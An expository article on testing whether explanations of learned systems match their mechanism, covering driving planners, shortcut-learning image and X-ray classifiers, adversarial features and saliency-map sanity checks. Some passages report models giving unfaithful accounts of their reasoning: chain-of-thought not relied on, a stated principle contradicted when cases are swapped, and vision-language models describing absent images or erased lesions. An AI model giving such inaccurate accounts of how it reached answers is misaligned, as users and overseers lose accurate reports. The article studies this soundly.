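# Do interpretable outputs of learned systems have interpretable causes? Testing whether explanations are faithful to mechanism

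## The question, and what counts as a faithful explanation

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Many learned systems give outputs that anyone can read. An image classifier gives a label, a language model writes sentences, and a self-driving car picks a path through a junction and may show its passengers a message. The system's mechanism is the computation that turns the input into the output. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read it the way they read the label or the message.

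Suppose a car of this kind brakes before a crossing and its screen correctly shows "pedestrian ahead". The message shows that some part of the system detected a pedestrian, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the braking depended on that detection. Most passengers would conclude without one that the car braked because of the pedestrian. They would be making two assumptions, either of which can be wrong: that an output they can understand has a cause they can understand, and that the cause is the one the output suggests.

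### Three braking rules that fit the same log

Suppose we have 100 scenes logged from a human driver. In 40 of them, a pedestrian is at the crossing, the car in front has its brake lights on, the driver's own car is slowing down, and the driver brakes. In the other 60, none of these is true, and the driver drives on. We can compare three simple rules that each use only one of the three cues.

| Scene | Pedestrian rule | Brake-light rule | Speed rule |
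|---|---|---|---|
| Logged, all three cues present | brake | brake | brake |
| Logged, no cue present | drive on | drive on | drive on |
| Pedestrian edited out | drive on | brake | brake |
| Brake lights edited to "off" | brake | drive on | brake |
| Speed reading edited to "steady" | brake | brake | drive on |

Every rule matches the driver in all 100 scenes, so no score on the log can distinguish them. Removing the pedestrian from a braking scene does distinguish them. This edit is an intervention, which means changing one thing while holding the rest fixed to see whether the output changes.

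More rules fit the log than the table suggests. Three cues that are each present or absent make eight combinations, and the log contains only two. A complete rule must also assign one of two actions to each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the log perfectly. Testing the system on one edited scene that shows a missing combination rules out half of them. A camera image holds far more than three cues, so many more rules could fit a log of real images.

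Real training has the same problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows, with examples from medical imaging, language processing and genomics, that a training procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but can behave very differently once in use. Some of these predictors rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

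Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, carried out the pedestrian edit on real video. They trained a network on part of a 104-hour collection of ordinary driving to output "Go" or "Stop". For each stop, they masked one tracked vehicle or pedestrian at a time, ran the network again, and treated the object whose removal produced the highest "Go" score as the cause. This object matched the one human annotators had marked in 92.9% of test cases for congestion, but in 35.7% for crossing pedestrians, which had only 84 test frames. A mismatch does not prove that the network stopped for something else, because the masking itself may have disturbed the network.

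An investigation like this can end in three ways. The cause may be the expected one, as when the car brakes for the pedestrian. It may be different but just as easy to state, as with the brake lights. Or nobody may find a short description, because the decision depends on thousands of small influences that no familiar word covers. In that last case an explanation still exists, in the sense that the full list of calculations leads to the output. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that added complexity makes an explanation harder to understand without making it any less an explanation. But nobody has found an interpretable cause, one that a person can state briefly and use to predict what the model will do when conditions change. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better description may turn up later.

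### Causes in the model and causes in the world

The pedestrian in the street may well have caused the car in front to brake and its lights to come on. If so, the pedestrian indirectly causes a car that follows the brake-light rule to stop, even though that car's own computation never used the pedestrian. Editing the pedestrian out of the image while leaving the lights on tests whether the computation used the pedestrian. Keeping the pedestrian off the street would not test this, because the car in front would then have had no reason to brake, and its lights would be off too.

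Confusing an explanation of a model with an explanation of the world can do harm. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. "Low risk because of asthma" correctly describes the model, but a hospital that used the model for triage would withhold the treatment that had lowered the risk. When researchers test an explanation of a model, they are testing whether it describes the model correctly, not whether it is true of the world.

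Lipton also distinguishes several meanings of "interpretable". A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it by hand, decomposable if each part has its own meaning, and algorithmically transparent if its training procedure is understood well enough to prove where training ends up. The braking rules are easily simulatable, but a large neural network is not, and neither is a decision tree with enough branches. Post-hoc explanation is separate from all of these. It is an account given after the fact, and it may not describe how the model works at all. Lipton remarks that humans are interpretable only in this last sense, since people may decide by one process and explain by another.

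### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the distinction that matters most. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. "Pedestrian ahead", as the reason for braking, is plausible under all three rules but faithful under only one. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

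Human approval cannot measure whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly determined its answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached those answers.

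In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) collected 6,984 video clips for which annotators, imagining themselves as driving instructors, wrote down what the driver did and why. They then trained a network to write such reasons for the actions of a learned controller. To tie the text to the controller, they made the text generator attend to the same image regions as the controller. This generally brought the explanations closer to what the annotators had written, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' reasons are often an observer's rationalisations, so the result is mainly evidence that the explanations are plausible.

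A model built to be readable needs the same checking. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) give the example of attention, a set of weights that a network uses to combine its intermediate results. The weights are easy to read, and people have used them to judge which words in a sentence mattered. But earlier layers may already have mixed information from different words, so a high weight at the fifth position doesn't necessarily mean the fifth word was important.

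It makes sense to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation and so will be wrong for some input. Every method would therefore fail a yes-or-no standard, and Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers kept proving this with one counterexample after another. They ask instead how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. For example, "pedestrian ahead" might be a faithful explanation of why a car brakes by day but not of why it brakes at night.

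*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly, relative to a given model, family of interventions and tolerance. Scores meant to measure how much each part of the input mattered are faithful if they predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, provided that training prepared the model for the states the interventions produce. Under this definition, calling an explanation faithful means little without specifying which changes it is supposed to predict.

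Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put a number on the degree. They gave a language model a case to judge, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked it for an answer and an explanation. Other models then had to predict its answer on a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

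gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models of the GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 generation, gains ranged from 11% to about 37%, so the explanations carried information. But 5–15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, a car had to kill either four men by going straight or four women by swerving. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

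Researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that no single form of explanation or metric is sufficient across tasks, and also tests whether existing faithfulness metrics are reliable.

### Four ways to test an explanation

Changing the input is the most direct test. If the car no longer brakes when the pedestrian is removed, the braking depended on the pedestrian in that scene. If it still brakes, the conclusion is less certain, because two causes may each be enough. Li and colleagues give the example of a car stopped behind another at a red light, which would stay stopped because of the light even if the car in front were removed. The edit can also mislead by producing an image unlike anything in training. And the test doesn't show what happens between input and output. Kästner and Crook,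 in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss an image model that classified an apple as a phone once someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label shows what changed the answer, but not why the model relied on the written word over the object. Researchers learned why by looking inside the model, where they found units that respond to both pictures and text.

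When a model writes an explanation before it answers, researchers can cut the text short, insert mistakes into it or paraphrase it, then let the model answer from the altered version. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) explains that if the answer changes, the model was not ignoring the text. It also found that models often needed relatively little of their reasoning to reach the same final answer, which suggests that they may not fully rely on it. Paraphrasing tests whether information is hidden in the exact wording, and *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) found little sign of that. These tests cannot show that an explanation is complete, because a text may influence the answer and still leave out the fact that decided it.

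The test also requires that the text can affect the action. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of learned driving systems, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish language used in training, language used while planning, and language produced afterwards as commentary, which can be rewritten without changing what the car does.

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern of internal activity linked to Texas appeared before the answer, "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that pattern and put in one linked to California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably have failed if the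 Texas reading had been wrong. One such result is not enough, because the altered part may only be correlated with the real cause, or a second route through the network may produce the same behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires several kinds of evidence together: restoring an internal state brings the behaviour back, removing a component (ablation) destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and all these results hold on new examples.

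Internal changes carry their own risk, because ordinary interventions can push a network into states it never reaches by itself. Suppose the natural states of a layer fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin, and take two states on its edge, (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*). A patch that combines the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc, at a distance of *r*√2 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use this case to illustrate the problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, and they measured the effect for three common methods. It is often harmless, but in constructed examples the unnatural state activated a dormant pathway that produced exactly the behaviour the experimenter expected, and so confirmed a false hypothesis.

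To test an explanation method, researchers can randomise the model by replacing its trained weights with random ones, then generate the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it does not depend on what the model learned. For example, a tool that outlines the nearest person in every image would mark the pedestrian whether the network used the pedestrian rule, used the brake-light rule or had learned nothing, so its outline cannot be evidence about what the network learned. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, and an explanation that changes may still be wrong.

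### Trajectories, and how researchers score them

In a self-driving car, the planner chooses where to go. It outputs a trajectory, which is a list of points along the car's path for the next few seconds, with a time for each. A separate controller then works the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the trajectory. A person can read a trajectory as easily as a line on a map, but it doesn't show why the planner chose that path.

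The usual way to score one is to compare it with what a human driver did. Average displacement error, or ADE, is the mean distance in metres between matching points:

ADE = (1/*N*) Σ ‖*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*‖

Here *pᵢ* is the planner's *i*-th point, *qᵢ* is the human's, and *N* is the number of points. A plan that stays one metre to the left of the human path has an ADE of 1. A plan that alternates between one metre left and one metre right at every point also has an ADE of 1, though no car could follow it comfortably. In simulated drives with one model, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found that plans from drives that ended in a collision lay closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 metres) than plans from drives that the car completed (2.0 metres).

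Comparing a model's plan with a recording of a human driver is an open-loop test. Such tests are easy to run, but *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that they never expose the model to the consequences of its own actions. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the plan moves the car and so determines what the cameras capture next. Small errors can then build up and take the car into situations the human driver never met. Guan and colleagues note that open-loop scoring also penalises a safe path that differs from the recorded one.

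Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank systems very differently. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven systems. UniAD had the lowest displacement error, 0.73 metres, and a closed-loop driving score of 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best driving score, 65.89. The rank correlation across the seven was −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. With so few systems, that is indistinguishable from chance. An open-loop score built from collisions, time to collision, staying on the drivable area, comfort and progress matched driving scores much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight systems, so the mismatch is partly due to what displacement error measures.

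The speed rule from the braking example shows how wide the gap can be. It matches the log perfectly, because the human driver had already begun to slow down in every scene that called for braking. But if the rule controlled a car approaching a pedestrian at a steady 40 kilometres an hour, the car would never brake, because the rule applies the brakes only when the speed is already falling. *LaWanle* (2026) notes a milder form of this problem in real benchmarks, where a model can reduce its displacement error by extrapolating the car's own motion.

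A closed-loop test would expose the speed rule at the first crossing, but it would miss the brake-light rule on any street where the car in front always stops for pedestrians. To tell that rule from the pedestrian rule, the test would still need a scene where someone steps out and no brake lights come on.

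## Image classifiers that give the right label for another reason

An image classifier outputs a simple, readable class label, such as "horse" or "pneumonia". Researchers usually judge a classifier by how often its labels are right on images not used in training. This score cannot distinguish between possible causes of a correct label, just as the 100 logged scenes could not distinguish between the three braking rules. In the next two cases, researchers found that correct labels had a cause they could state in a few words, but that was unrelated to the horse or the disease.

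### A photographer's tag on horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that computer-vision researchers used for years to compare their systems. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises many small patches of a picture and adds up the evidence. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60% respectively.

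To find out which parts of a picture produced the score for "horse", the researchers worked backwards from the score. At each step they divided it among the inputs in proportion to what each had contributed:

*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ (*zᵢⱼ* / Σₖ *zₖⱼ*) *Rⱼ*

Here *Rⱼ* is the share already assigned to unit *j*, and *zᵢⱼ* is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*. If a unit has a share of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two pixels, the pixels get shares of 4 and 2. The shares of all the pixels add up to the original score. Colouring each pixel by its share gives a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input said to matter most for the output.

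The map marked the horse and its rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it marked the lower left corner, where the picture had a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such tags in about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures. The test pictures came from the same collection, so relying on the tag raised the classifier's score, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

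The saliency map suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, but a saliency map is itself an explanation that may be wrong, so the researchers tested it by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The deep network's output hardly changed after the same edit, so the edit had not simply spoiled the picture, and the Fisher vector classifier's label had depended on the tag. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier output "horse", which showed that the tag could produce the label with no horse present.

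Most horse pictures have no tag, so the tag does not explain every correct "horse" label. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the saliency maps for horses and found four patterns. One marked a horse and rider, another marked hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course, and two marked the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

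The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. People looking through the maps one by one had missed the shortcut, but sorting the maps exposed it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Researchers call such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

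### Marks of the hospital on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published classifiers that detected the disease in chest X-rays with very high scores. The groups had often taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such classifiers to learn what the classifiers relied on.

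The researchers assembled two datasets. Dataset I drew its positive cases from a few hundred X-rays found in scientific publications and on websites, and added 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, with positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain. They then trained networks on each dataset and tested them on unseen X-rays from both.

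DeGrave and colleagues scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive X-ray gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Networks trained on Dataset I had an AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources and 0.76 on Dataset II, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. For networks trained on Dataset II, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70, so taking the X-rays from one region had not solved the problem.

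Such a drop could have other explanations. The positive X-rays from publications may have shown unusually clear signs of disease, which would make the task different in the other dataset. So the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, but the gap remained (0.973 inside, 0.74 outside). Using simpler classifiers did not close it either.

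Saliency maps suggested that the networks sometimes used the lungs, but often used arrows, the edges of the picture, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. As with the horse tag, the researchers tested this by editing images, this time by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray.

The network's output was in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability it assigned to COVID-19. For the negative X-ray, the swap raised the output from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in probability from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. For the positive X-ray, it lowered the output from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%. To check that the disturbance alone was not responsible, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than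 the letter swap on the negative X-ray, and none did on the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray also raised the output, because patients in the positive source tended to appear in that position.

The networks did make some use of the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones. It changed the letters and borders, but it also changed the lungs as a radiologist would expect. Still, they concluded that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease.

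An earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, shows how well the hospital alone can predict pneumonia. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Pneumonia was much more common in one of the two systems, so ranking patients by their hospital's average pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 without using the X-rays.

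Shortcuts are not inevitable. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a classifier that did about as well elsewhere as at home:

| Classifier | AUC, training sources | AUC, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, trained on Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| COVID-19, trained on Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia, two hospital systems | 0.931 | 0.815 |
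| COVID-19, 2022 model | 0.82 | 0.79–0.82 |

The test sets differ, so the rows are not a ranking. But the classifiers with nearly perfect scores on internal test data dropped the most on external data, which suggests that a nearly perfect internal score is a reason for suspicion. The 2022 model found only about half of the positive cases at its fixed threshold, so it is not a finished diagnostic tool either.

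Much of the difference seems to come from how people collect the data. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek audited hundreds of models and found that network design mattered little, while better data mattered a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a more direct check, which used detectors that each respond to one irrelevant property to try to separate positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast alone separated the two in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals.

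Testing a classifier at another hospital helps, but it can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a classifier can use sex as a cue and still perform well in the outside test.

### Training on patterns that people cannot see

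Anyone can see the tag and the letters once someone points them out, but classifiers can also depend on patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people don't notice the change, yet a classifier gives it the wrong label. Many researchers had treated these errors as flaws in the classifier that had no basis in the data.

A classifier could use a pattern that people can't see. Suppose each of a picture's 1,000 pixels is brighter than average by 0.01 in pictures of cats and darker by 0.01 in pictures of dogs. Random variation of about 0.1 in every pixel hides this difference from any viewer. But if a classifier adds up all the pixels, the signal grows to +10 or −10, while the random variation grows only to 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2. The sign of the sum is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time. Darkening every pixel of a cat picture by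 0.02, far less than the random variation, changes the signal from +10 to −10, and the classifier outputs "dog".

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real pictures contain patterns like this. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

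E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change *δ* that an adversary is allowed to make:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0

The sum of pixels in the cat example is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, even one that isn't robust or that a person couldn't see.

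To test whether such features are real, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else could help. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original pictures and labels.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class. For a picture of a dog, this might be "cat".
3. They altered the picture within a small limit until the classifier from step 1 output "cat". To a person, it was still a picture of a dog.
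4. They replaced the label "dog" with "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered pictures with their new labels.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered test pictures with correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, they chose the target class at random, so what people see in a picture no longer predicted its label. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". They also repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes.

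| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. The fixed rule's result is lower but more striking, because a classifier that had learned the visible shapes from that training set would call every dog in the test a cat and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier could reach 43.7% only by using the slight alterations from step 3, so these must resemble something in ordinary pictures of cats.

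In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a classifier that resists small alterations. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that also resisted such alterations well, which suggests that much of classifiers' weakness to them comes from the data, not only the training method.

The cause of the label is harder to explain here than in the horse and X-ray cases. Researchers know the pattern is a cause because altering it changes the label, but nobody can describe it in a few words or recognise it in a new picture. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This conclusion goes a little further than their experiment. The experiment shows that invisible patterns are enough for a fairly accurate classifier,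 and the success of adversarial examples shows that ordinary classifiers use them. Neither result measures how much these patterns contribute to a typical correct label, and a visible shape may still account for a good part of it.

### Replies to the experiment

The online journal Distill published a discussion of the paper in August 2019. In one response, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful pattern in the data. They fool the classifier they were made for but not others, and a new classifier trained on them does not learn to recognise ordinary pictures. Some adversarial examples are therefore just defects of one classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim that useful invisible features exist, not that these features explain every adversarial example.

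Another objection is that the alterations may have added some visible content. If making a dog picture pass for a cat also makes it very slightly cat-shaped, the new classifier could be learning from the shape. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect for the random labels and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. Visible content cannot explain the accuracy under the fixed rule, where it points to the wrong class.

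Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* raises the problem that, under the definition, a feature could count as useful but not robust merely because it mixes a visible, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues agree that the definition permits this, but point out that a classifier trained on such mixtures would have failed on ordinary pictures. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) credit the commenters with refining their understanding, partly by showing what useful but fragile features can look like.

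These features may also not be general. All the classifiers in the experiment learned by predicting labels. A pattern that helps with that task might be useless to a network that learns in another way, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. The pattern would then reflect the kind of training more than it reflects cats. Ilyas and colleagues showed that the patterns carry over between five network designs, but did not show that they carry over between kinds of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition inside the network, which means that the network represents more features than it has units to keep them apart.

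People may be able to pick up on some of what sways a classifier in adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people saw such images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, they chose correctly more often than chance. But they were guessing the computer's label rather than giving their own, so the result is only weak evidence that adversarial changes affect what people themselves see.

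### Audits of current medical models

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two ordinary X-ray classifiers trained on images from the American hospital that had supplied DeGrave's negative cases. The average AUC of one, DenseNet-121, fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 in one outside collection and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in another. DeGrave and colleagues saw a larger drop with the same network design, so the difference probably has more to do with the data and the task than with progress in the networks.

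Good ranking was not enough to make the classifier usable, because a hospital also needs a threshold above which it treats an X-ray as positive. With the threshold set at the original hospital, DenseNet-121 found 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) there, but only 0.8% in the first outside collection, although it still ranked those cases well.

Many current systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in words. The question gives them another source of shortcuts. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it beat the leading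 models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The models in this test often described the missing pictures in detail and based their answers on the descriptions. Such an explanation cannot be faithful, because there was no picture to describe. Yet Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and descriptions of real pictures. When they told one model, GPT-5.1, that it had no picture and should guess, its accuracy fell.

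Taking away the whole picture does not show whether an answer about a tumour depends on the tumour. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, made a more precise edit. They took 219 scans and other medical images with a visible lesion and used an image-editing program to fill in the lesion with plausible tissue. As a control, they filled in a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. They then asked a yes-or-no question about each version, such as whether the image showed a polyp, and calculated a gap:

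gap = (share of "no" answers after erasing the lesion) − (share of "no" answers after the control edit)

An undecided answer counts as "no". A model has a gap of 0 if it always gives the same answer or if it outputs "no" whenever it detects editing. A model that depends entirely on the lesion has a gap of 1.

Nine commercial models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, were right on 83–89% of the images that still had their lesion. When the lesion was removed, they still reported it in 41–62% of cases, with gaps of 0.27 to 0.47. The problem remained when three of the models were given warnings, solved examples and more reasoning.

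This is partly because the erasing was imperfect. Specialists looked at 36 of the erased images without knowing which had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 images they judged free of it, the nine models reported it 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 32–56%). The sample is small and more radiologists are still reading the images, but leftover traces of the lesion are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

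The question alone does not explain it either. When Gurram and colleagues replaced the images with plain grey ones, all nine models requested a better image and none reported a finding. This may not be an improvement on the invented pictures in *Mirage*, because the tests differ. Gurram and colleagues supplied a grey image instead of none, and their instructions listed requesting a better image as a possible answer.

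Audits have become more exact since the horse tag, with matched edits checked by specialists, but the shortcuts have become harder to identify. Lapuschkin and colleagues could point to a tag in a corner. When a model still reports a polyp that has been erased, the cause might be the surrounding tissue, an instrument in view, a trace of the edit or the wording of the question. Wording does matter, since the models reported erased polyps about 27% of the time when the question mentioned polyps and 52% when it asked more generally about abnormalities, although some of those general answers may have been right about something else in the image.

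Researchers have also begun to train models to avoid these shortcuts. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a method that penalises a model for giving the same answer when the original image is replaced with a similar-looking one that has a different correct answer. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images like those in their test. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and had a gap of 0.76, far better than any of the commercial models.

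They then tested the model on unedited images, using 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos. Both frames in a pair came from the same patient, but only one showed a polyp. The model's gap was 0.24, the same as before the special training. A later version reached 0.61 on videos from a new hospital, but only after they had added unedited images to the training. In another test, that version reported 22.0% of the erased lesions, up from 8.3%.

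## Saliency maps tested on random networks and on steering

The saliency map marked the copyright tag on the horse pictures, which suggested that the classifier relied on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by removing the tag, which changed the label. Many maps are never checked this way. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observe in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that researchers have often been guided by how visually appealing the maps are.

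### From a gradient to a picture

An image classifier computes a score *S* for each class from the brightness of the pixels, *x₁*, *x₂* and so on. The most basic saliency map shows how quickly the score for one class would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient:

*Eᵢ* = ∂*S* / ∂*xᵢ*

The map colours pixel *i* by *Eᵢ*, often ignoring whether the value is positive or negative.

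Take a picture with only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a network that computes

*S* = 2 · min(*x₁*, 0.5) + *x₂*

Brightening the first pixel raises the score until the pixel reaches half brightness and has no effect after that. The picture (1, 0.2) scores 1.2. A slight change to its first pixel doesn't affect the score, while a slight change to its second pixel changes the score by an equal amount. The gradient is therefore (0, 1), and the map marks only the second pixel. The gradient is right about these small changes but misleading about large ones, since blacking out the first pixel would lower the score by 1 and blacking out the second would lower it by only 0.2.

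Researchers have devised many variants, partly to deal with this problem:

- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, which gives (0, 0.2) in the example.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of pictures that runs from a baseline, usually black, to the actual picture, and multiplies the average by the pixel's change in brightness. The first pixel's gradient is 2 in the darker half of the series and 0 in the brighter half, so the method gives (1, 0.2).
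- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the picture with random noise added.
- Guided Backpropagation works out the gradient backwards through the layers, but replaces negative values with zero on the way.
- GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters all over the picture) and adds up the filters' outputs, weighting each by how strongly the score depends on it. Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by the Guided Backpropagation map.
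- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input.
- SHAP averages the change in the output when a feature joins different combinations of the other features.

All of these are attribution methods, which means that they give each part of the input a number for its importance.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods by destroying what a network had learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output to the input, and remade the maps at each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest alone, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing.

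In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on the result. The network memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than chance on new ones because it had learned no connection between what a digit looks like and which digit it is.

| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
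|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes |
| GradCAM | changes | changes, and breaks into pieces |
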